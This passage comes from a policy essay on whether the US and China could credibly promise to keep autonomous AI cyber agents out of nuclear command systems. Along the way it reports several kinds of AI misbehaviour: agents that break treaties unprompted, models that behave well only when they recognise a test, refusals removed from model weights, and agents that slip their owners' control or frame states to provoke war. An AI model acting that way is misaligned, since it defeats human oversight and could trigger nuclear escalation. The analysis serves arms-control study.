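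Acton thinks unilateral restraint and norms agreed between states might reduce the danger in the short term. Unilateral restraint suits the ground-station case fairly well, because a state can instruct its own agents to avoid military satellite stations without revealing which ones it suspects of having a nuclear role.

### Is a ban on autonomy enough?

Critics can object that a commitment that covers only autonomous agents leaves the main danger in place, because a human spy's code can frighten officials as much as an agent's. A state could also comply by having a person approve the last step into the network, which would make no difference to the victim.

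In the earlier Bayes example, which uses invented figures, the government found an intruder in 424 of 1,000 crises once cheap agents had made spying more common, and a strike followed in 16. If a ban on autonomous agents worked perfectly and returned harmless intrusions to their earlier level, the government would find an intruder in 114 crises. The ban would prevent almost three-quarters of the alarms, but it would not prevent those caused by human spies.

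A successful ban would also make each remaining discovery of an intruder more alarming, because the chance that a strike followed would rise from about 4% to 14%. If the ban covered human spies too, and the government found a harmless intruder in only 1% of crises without a strike, it would have about 26 alarms in 1,000 crises, and a strike would follow about 62% of them. On the earlier figures, that is more than enough to justify delegating launch authority but not enough to justify a launch.

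Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer expect almost the opposite. They argue that once a norm exists, governments could more readily assume that someone other than a state was responsible for a violation, which would calm the crisis. This could happen if the two governments trusted each other to keep the promise, but in a severe crisis they probably would not. The victim might reason that its rival would break such an important promise only for a very important purpose. The broader ban would still be worth having if it prevented enough alarms, but its drafters should not expect the few remaining alarms to be easier to handle.

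Supporters of the narrower promise can reply that it is easier to obtain. A ban on all operations would require a government to stop spying on NC3 altogether, while a ban on autonomous agents would let it keep using human spies. The narrower ban would also extend the principle of human control that the American and Chinese presidents endorsed in 2024, as AsiaOne notes. Both governments have reasons to fear that an AI system could start a crisis neither intended. China warned in a 2021 position paper, which Lonergan quotes, that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation". Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, gave a similar warning at a UN meeting in Geneva in June 2026.

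The narrower promise may also avoid the dispute that Levite and colleagues described, because a government can promise not to send autonomous agents into NC3 systems without admitting that its human hackers have ever entered them.

These are good reasons to think the narrower promise has a better chance, but they don't show that it would be easy to get. By mid-September 2026 neither government had publicly endorsed the Brookings–Tsinghua proposals, according to AsiaOne. China also argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, so it may suspect that any limit the United States suggests is a trap. The sacrifice will also grow as agents improve. An intelligence service gives up little by making this promise while its best hackers are human, but it would give up much more if agents became the only practical way into a well-defended network.

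Governments could both ban autonomous agents from NC3 and adopt NTI's approval rule for operations that people run. The rule would allow some spying but make a national leader responsible for it. NTI also recommends dropping policies that threaten a nuclear response to a cyberattack. Each country could do this without an agreement, and it would ease the danger whether the intruder was a person or an agent. The experts in NTI's dialogue warned that any of the agreed measures might be very difficult or even impossible to verify.

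## What would make such a commitment credible

A rival will believe a promise if breaking it would be detectable, harmful to the government that made it, or impossible. Most diplomatic assurances meet none of these conditions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes private assurances as "cheap talk" because a government gives up nothing by making them, so they reveal little about what it will do. The paper examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use much more powerful AI to threaten their survival. An exclusion commitment is narrower, but it raises the same problem, and governments keep almost everything about their nuclear command systems secret.

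### Why secret access is hard to give up

Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) explain in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* why promises about hacking NC3 are unusually hard to believe. A state can show off its nuclear missiles without weakening them, because a rival that knows about them still can't stop them all. The Soviet Union paraded missiles through Red Square and let American satellites photograph its bases. But a way into a command network loses its value once the rival learns of it and closes the hole. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and defenders patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery.

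If a state describes its access to a rival's systems in enough detail to be believed, the rival can use the description to remove that access, but a vague description sounds like a bluff. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem.

The same secrecy makes it hard to prove that the access is gone. A government could announce that it had left a rival's warning network, but proving it would mean revealing how it got in, and the rival would still wonder about other routes. Inspectors also cannot watch a state delete every copy of a program the way they can watch a crew cut up a missile.

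Governments also have a military reason to keep such access. They may want it to limit the damage if deterrence fails, even if they sincerely hope never to use it. Gartzke and Lindsay point out that the United States would benefit from an agreement that kept this capability from other countries, but would still have strong incentives to prepare its own.

The American experts in the study by Levite and colleagues had similar doubts. They assumed China would start any conflict and worried that promising to stay out of Chinese command systems would weaken deterrence. The Chinese experts generally welcomed the idea because it would reduce the pressure on China to enlarge its arsenal and raise its alert levels. They also had less to give up, since they doubted China could carry out an equally effective attack.

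Gartzke and Lindsay are most worried about an undetected intrusion. In a crisis, neither side backs down, because the intruder knows it has crippled the victim's forces and the victim thinks those forces still work. The intruder can't correct the victim's mistake without losing its advantage. Discovery might be safer, because a victim that learns it is weaker than it thought may compromise. But it may also rush to use its weapons before it loses them.

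This is a reason for an exclusion commitment even if nobody would mistake spying for an attack. It also makes the commitment harder to enforce, because the victim would not know about the most dangerous violation.

### When cheating pays

A simple model shows what it would take to keep a government to its word. Let G be what the government gains by secretly breaking the promise, and V the value of the restraint it would lose if its rival found out and stopped complying too. Let q be the chance that this happens. The government keeps the promise if:

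G ≤ qV

Suppose, for illustration, that mutual restraint is worth 4 units a year and the government expects it to last ten years, so its total value, V, is 40. If the gain from breaking the commitment, G, is 10, the chance of being caught must be at least 25% to remove the incentive to break it.

That is harder to reach than it sounds, because the rival has to find the intruder, work out who sent it and be willing to act. If it finds half of all intrusions, correctly attributes half of those and always acts, q is exactly 25%. If it instead keeps quiet half the time, to protect its methods or avoid a crisis, q falls to 12.5% and cheating becomes the better choice.

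| Situation | G | V | Chance of being caught needed for compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint expected to last ten years | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| Accidents likely to end it after five years | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| War expected to end it after two years | 10 | 8 | No chance is high enough |
| War expected after two years, but the rival has good backups | 4 | 8 | 50% |

When leaders expect war soon, even certain detection would not deter cheating, because they would gain 10 units and lose only 8. The gain may also grow, since they are more likely to use the access. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) describes a related danger, called escalation inversion, in which an acute crisis can tempt states to use cyber weapons early because war seems likely anyway and the weapons seem to work best by surprise. If the only penalty for cheating is the end of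 the agreement, the promise is therefore weakest when a first strike is most plausible.

The last row of the table is more hopeful. If a government can keep sending orders after losing a network, its rival gains less from access to that network. A government that improves its own backups therefore gives its rival less reason to cheat, even when war is close.

The model assumes that someone decides to cheat. No penalty can deter an intrusion that nobody ordered, but the prospect of losing the agreement gives an agent's owner a reason to be careful. With V at 40, the owner should be willing to spend up to 4 units on precautions that cut the chance of an agreement-ending accident by ten percentage points.

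### Why accidents need an explanation

If a promise succeeds in reducing harmless intrusions, any intrusion that is still discovered is more likely to mean a strike. In the earlier Bayes example, cutting harmless intrusions to 1% of crises raised that probability from 14% to about 62%, assuming that a state planning a first strike would ignore the promise.

Years of good behaviour could offset part of this increase by making the government less suspicious. If it initially put the chance of a strike at 1% instead of 2%, the 62% would fall to about 45%, which is still alarming for an intrusion that may have been an accident.

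The owner of a stray agent needs a way to convince the victim that the intrusion was an accident. Suppose honest owners manage this 80% of the time. How far the victim can trust such an explanation then depends on how often a state planning a strike could pass off its intrusion as an accident.

| How often an attacker's false explanation works | Chance of a strike if the victim accepts an explanation | Chance of a strike if it does not |
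|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29% | 87% |
| 2% | 4% | 89% |

On the earlier figures, a 29% chance still justifies delegating launch authority, whereas a 4% chance justifies only dispersing forces. An incident channel is therefore useful only if its messages contain something an attacker would find hard to fake.

The last column shows that the channel itself creates a danger. Once governments expect an explanation, silence alarms them more, and the figures in that column come close to the 91% that would justify a launch. But the owner may be silent because it hasn't noticed that its agent is missing, as happened to OpenAI for several days in July. The victim should allow for this delay, especially in the first hours.

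### What a rival could check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification as a process or tool that gives one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Nuclear treaties have relied on physical measurements for verification. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

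Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent measurement for AI. Researchers can examine a model's inner workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

According to Patell and Guest, a rival would have to believe both that the AI systems it knows about will not do what is forbidden and that no other systems are hidden from it. The second is especially hard to establish for cyber agents. An agreement on training AI can focus on large data centres, because training the most capable models requires enormous computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long, even for a state willing to spend billions on cheating. Running an existing agent takes much less computing power than training it, and an intelligence agency could do it in a building that is already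 secret.

Most of the checking would therefore fall to the defender, who can search its own networks without permission. If its investigators find an intruder, they have direct evidence of a breach, which no inspection of the other side's laboratories could provide. But they may be unable to convince anyone else, because publishing the evidence could reveal how the warning network works and how they monitor it, and the accused government could say they invented it. If they find no intruder, that is only weak evidence of compliance, because the most skilled intruders avoid detection.

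A promise that bans only autonomous agents is easier to negotiate than one that bans every intrusion, but harder to verify. Under either ban, the defender must show that the rival was in the network. The narrower one also requires showing that no human was choosing the steps. Fast, round-the-clock activity suggests a machine, but an owner can slow an agent down, and a person may have approved its actions in batches.

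### Published orders and human authorization

A government could publish an order that bars its hackers from sending autonomous agents into foreign NC3. Levite and colleagues favour an approval rule like NTI's for attacks on NC3 in a conflict. They also suggest holding senior leaders accountable for what their cyber operators do there, even if the leaders never expressly authorized it, which would prevent a president from shifting the blame to a junior officer or an agent.

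A rival can read a published order to keep AI cyber agents away from nuclear command, control and communications systems, but cannot see whether anyone obeys it or whether it has a secret exception. The order still makes cheating somewhat riskier, because more officials know the rule and one of them might refuse to break it or leak that others have.

Patell and Guest use the term "tying hands" for steps that increase the penalty for breaking a promise later. They doubt that public opinion would impose much of a penalty, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit. A new president can also withdraw an order, and the president who issued it may think differently once a war begins.

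Legislation would be harder to reverse. US law normally requires the president to tell congressional committees about a covert action within 48 hours of approving it and before it starts. Exceptions can keep most members uninformed for a long time, and Patell and Guest suggest tightening them. A rival would never see the reports, but it would know that people outside the White House had a chance to object. But the law may not cover military cyber operations, so an exclusion commitment might need its own reporting rule.

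### Restraints built into the agents

A state could try to build the commitment into its agents instead of relying on officials to obey an order. In *Treaty-Following AI* (2025), Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi describe an agent that generally carries out its government's instructions but refuses to do anything that would violate a chosen treaty. Before acting, the agent would find the relevant clauses, compare possible readings of them and estimate the risk of a breach. If the risk was too high, it would refuse. One use they suggest is keeping agents out of designated national data networks.

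Maas and Olasunkanmi are particularly worried about agents they call "henchmen", which break a treaty without being told to because they calculate that this will help their government. A rival would struggle to distinguish such a violation from one that officials had ordered, so even an honest government could find it hard to make a believable promise. They also cite experiments in which AI agents were much more likely than people to go along with requests to cheat.

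If a rival could confirm that every agent had this restraint, the promise would hold even after officials changed their minds. For now, the restraint itself is unreliable. A model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test, and its written reasoning may not reflect what determines its actions. *Mind the Gap* (2026) identifies the weak point as the assumption that a model can reflect on a legal question and decide to refuse.

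An agent that reasons well about law could also break the commitment through ignorance. It may know the text of the treaty but not know that a satellite ground station carries launch orders. In Anthropic's tests, Claude repeatedly treated real companies as part of a simulation. An agent that made the same mistake in a warning network would not think the treaty applied.

Confirming the restraint from outside would be even harder. Patell and Guest note that anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can cheaply remove its trained refusals. A rival that inspected the original model therefore couldn't be sure that the government was using the same version. The government could also give the forbidden task to an unrestrained agent run by another department, a loophole that Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledge.

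Controls outside the model depend less on its judgement. A separate program could block every command aimed at a machine that officials have not approved. This would work best while the agent's traffic passes through its owner's servers, and less well once the agent runs inside the rival's network. The owner could also switch the program off. Technical restraints are therefore much better at helping an honest government avoid accidents than at proving its honesty to a rival.

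### Lists and markers of forbidden systems

An agent can avoid forbidden systems only if it can recognise them. Levite and colleagues describe several ways to define what is off limits. The two governments could agree on a general description of core NC3, covering command posts, warning satellites and radars, nuclear weapons, the links between them and essential support such as power supplies. Or each could give the other a list of particular systems. A government that left a system off its list would have to accept that the other side might enter that system by accident without breaking the promise.

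A list of off-limits systems prevents a violator from claiming not to have known that a system was covered, but it doesn't show rivals whether a state is keeping its commitment. A general description of those systems gives an attacker less help in choosing targets, though it leaves more borderline cases.

Warning satellites may be the easiest place to start, since rivals already know a good deal about which satellites these are. Levite and colleagues note that a ban on attacking space-based warning systems would not require either side to reveal the boundaries of its NC3. If the ban covered every kind of attack, the two sides would also not need to argue about which weapons were allowed.

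Hashing a list of protected internet addresses would help only a little. A government could publish a hash of each address, so that an agent could check one address without reading the others. But IPv4, the older and still common addressing system, has only about 4.3 billion addresses, and an attacker could quickly hash them all and compare the results with the list. Nuclear networks that are cut off from the internet may not have public addresses to list.

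A digital marker would put the warning on the machine itself. The International Committee of the Red Cross has been developing a digital emblem to protect medical and humanitarian computer systems. A marker on a nuclear command system could be visible only from inside, so that it would not reveal the system to everyone on the internet. An agent that entered by mistake would see the marker and could withdraw.

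By then the agent would already have broken a strict ban on entry, and its presence could cause alarm before it left. A hostile agent could use the marker to confirm it had found the right target. A government might also put markers on its conventional networks to protect them in a war, and its rival would have trouble proving this without breaking in. Markers are therefore useful mainly between states that already want to avoid an accident.

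### Separating nuclear from conventional networks

If nuclear and conventional forces used separate networks, an agent sent against troops or air defences would be less likely to end up in NC3. Each side would also give up less by promising to stay out, because it would not have to spare networks that it wanted to disrupt in a conventional war. Governments can partly demonstrate this separation. A state could announce that a new satellite will carry only nuclear communications, and its rivals could look for signs of other traffic.

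Separating nuclear communications from conventional ones is expensive and can remove useful spare routes. If a nuclear message can travel only on a few dedicated links, each link becomes a more attractive target. An intruder discovered there would also be more alarming, because it could not plausibly claim to be after conventional forces. Separation should therefore make false alarms less frequent but more serious.

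Gartzke and Lindsay recommend isolating the most critical systems while keeping several ways to send an order. They also favour using a mix of components, so that one flaw does not affect everything, and warn that older equipment may lack modern safeguards. They add that a state should find a way to let its rivals know it could keep operating after an attack, because hidden backups do not deter attacks.

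A rival might object even to defensive improvements. One Chinese participant in the study by Levite and colleagues said China would see resilience measures as a threat if they were meant to offset the other side's nuclear capability. The same participant supported isolation, backups and more secure supply chains, which protect a state's own systems. These measures need no agreement, and they reduce the gain from cheating (G in the compliance model) whether or not the rival is honest.

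### Reporting accidents and responding to breaches

Levite and colleagues suggest a procedure that requires no list of protected systems. A government that finds an intruder in what it considers core NC3 would notify the state it suspects. That state would then stop and withdraw at once, unless it could give a reassuring explanation. If it was not responsible, it could help find out who was.

Withdrawal is better evidence than a denial because the intruder gives up access that a state about to attack would badly want to keep. It is not conclusive, since the intruder may have another way in. The agent's owner could strengthen its case by handing over the agent's code and a record of what the agent did. This would expose the owner's methods, but its willingness to expose them is part of what makes the explanation believable.

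A government could also prepare evidence before each operation by giving its rival an encrypted list of the approved targets. It would reveal the key only after an accident, so that the rival could check that its warning system was not on the list. A careful cheater could supply a misleading list, so this too would be only partial proof, and few intelligence agencies would readily agree to it.

Reciprocity gives both sides a reason to continue their restraint, but it is difficult when neither can see what the other is doing. If each government ends its restraint after one suspected breach, a single accident or false accusation could destroy the agreement. Asking for an explanation first would make the agreement last longer, which increases V in the compliance model.

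Credibility also depends on how a government responds to a proven breach. If it breaks into the other side's NC3 in return, it creates a second dangerous intrusion. Imposing sanctions, expelling diplomats or suspending other cooperation would punish the breach without creating that danger. The threatened penalty has to be large enough to deter a breach, however, and the United States and China are already using many of these penalties in other disputes.

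### When a third party is responsible

An exclusion commitment between two states does not bind anyone else. Levite and colleagues point out that a third party could pose as the United States while attacking China, or as China while attacking the United States. Either country could also pretend to be a third party or use one as a proxy. They propose that each government control the operations it directs, those that come from its territory, those that use tools it developed, and those of allies over which it has considerable influence. The American experts thought that such steps by China would build trust, but the Chinese experts doubted that the steps were feasible in the political climate of 2021.

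If an attacker deliberately framed someone else in a nuclear crisis, the consequences would be severe. Gartzke and Lindsay expect the victim to have few suspects in such a crisis, which may make attribution seem easy. More third parties would also weaken the promise between honest rivals. In the compliance model, if the victim could correctly attribute only a quarter of the intrusions it found instead of half, q would fall from 25% to 12.5%, and cheating would be worthwhile.

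A catalytic war is a war or crisis between two nuclear-armed states that a third party deliberately provokes. Strategists have usually imagined the third party as a small nuclear power, an ally or a terrorist group. In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (September 2026), the nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda argues that it could also be an AI agent that pays for its own computing and keeps itself running without human involvement.

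Such an agent would not need to want a nuclear war. In one of Panda's scenarios, two nuclear-armed states are trying to regulate the computing infrastructure the agent depends on. It benefits from a crisis between them, so it attacks one and makes the other look responsible. In another, an agent spends years posing as a reliable online analyst of a country's missiles, then, during a crisis, publishes false evidence that the country has moved its warheads. This second agent never touches a nuclear network, so a promise about NC3 would not apply to it.

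Panda also imagines an agent forging messages between the two governments. Forgery is a particular problem for incident notification, because a false confession or a false accusation could arrive through the channel meant to prevent a war. The channel would need strong authentication and a second way to confirm important messages. Panda warns that even if a government discovered the agent, it might believe under pressure that its adversary was controlling the agent.

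These scenarios are speculative, and Panda accepts that their plausibility depends on assumptions about how well developers can align such systems and what infrastructure the systems would use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers and did not fund themselves. But an agent can cause much of this trouble without being financially independent, because the victim faces nearly the same problem if the agent's owner has lost track of it.

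States can agree on how to respond to an ownerless agent, even though they can't make it keep a promise. Levite and colleagues suggest choosing a diplomatic channel in advance for governments to deny involvement in a suspected operation. Governments could also agree to exchange samples of the intruding code, which might reveal that the same intruder was in both countries' networks. These arrangements would have to prevent guilty states from blaming their own operations on an ownerless agent.

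### Is an unverifiable promise better than none?

There are serious arguments against such a promise. An honest state would give up access that might save lives in a war, while a cheater would keep it. The honest state's leaders might also relax and spend less on defence. If they later found an intruder, they would be more alarmed than if there had been no promise, as the Bayes example shows. Cheating would also be harder for a government with independent courts, legislators and journalists, so the burden might be uneven. American experts told Levite and colleagues that they doubted China would make and uphold similar commitments even if the United States went first.

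Many governments have made the same argument against international cyber rules in general. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2017), in *Why the World Needs an International Cyberwar Convention*, reports that they cite the difficulty of verification and the speed of technological change, though she still supports a convention. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in 2026 that the problem of speed is real but often overstated for agreements on AI and nuclear weapons. Armed forces take years to adopt a new technology, so an agreement need not become outdated with each new model. Many AI standards and testing practices are also partly public, so an agreement could refer to them more easily than to a classified programme.

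This is a good answer to the objection about speed, but it doesn't solve verification. Although a public test can show that a model usually stays within its limits, it can't show which model an intelligence agency is using.

A promise can change what a government does even if outsiders cannot check that it is kept. Officials can write the rule into orders, teach operators to recognise nuclear systems and require engineers to build limits into an agent before deployment. Levite and colleagues recommend that each government review the policy, technical, operational, intelligence and legal risks of its cyber operations. They think these reviews would make leaders more cautious even if the reviews were completely secret, because leaders would not want to have to explain how a mistake started a war.

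A commitment to prevent accidental intrusions is credible because neither government wants them. A state that never meant to send its agents into a warning system has no reason to cheat on a rule that stops them from straying into one. It could adopt the rule without promising anything, but a promise gives officials something to cite when a commander wants to drop the precautions. How much difference this would make is unknown, since the relevant orders and reviews are secret.

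The promise also does not have to convince a rival completely. Patell and Guest argue that when a rival is already uncertain about a state's intentions, a modest increase in its confidence may be enough to prevent drastic action. In the first Bayes calculation, the government that found an intruder put the chance of a strike at 14%. On the earlier figures, evidence that lowered this estimate below 10% would be enough to stop the government from delegating launch authority.

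None of this makes the promise a safe substitute for defence. A government can avoid much of the danger of false confidence by protecting its networks as if the promise did not exist. But if it complied, it would still give up access to its rival's systems without being sure that the rival had done the same. That sacrifice is greatest in wartime, when governments have the strongest motive to limit damage. Levite and colleagues include the option of a commitment that applies only in peacetime, which would protect less but give rivals more reason to believe it.
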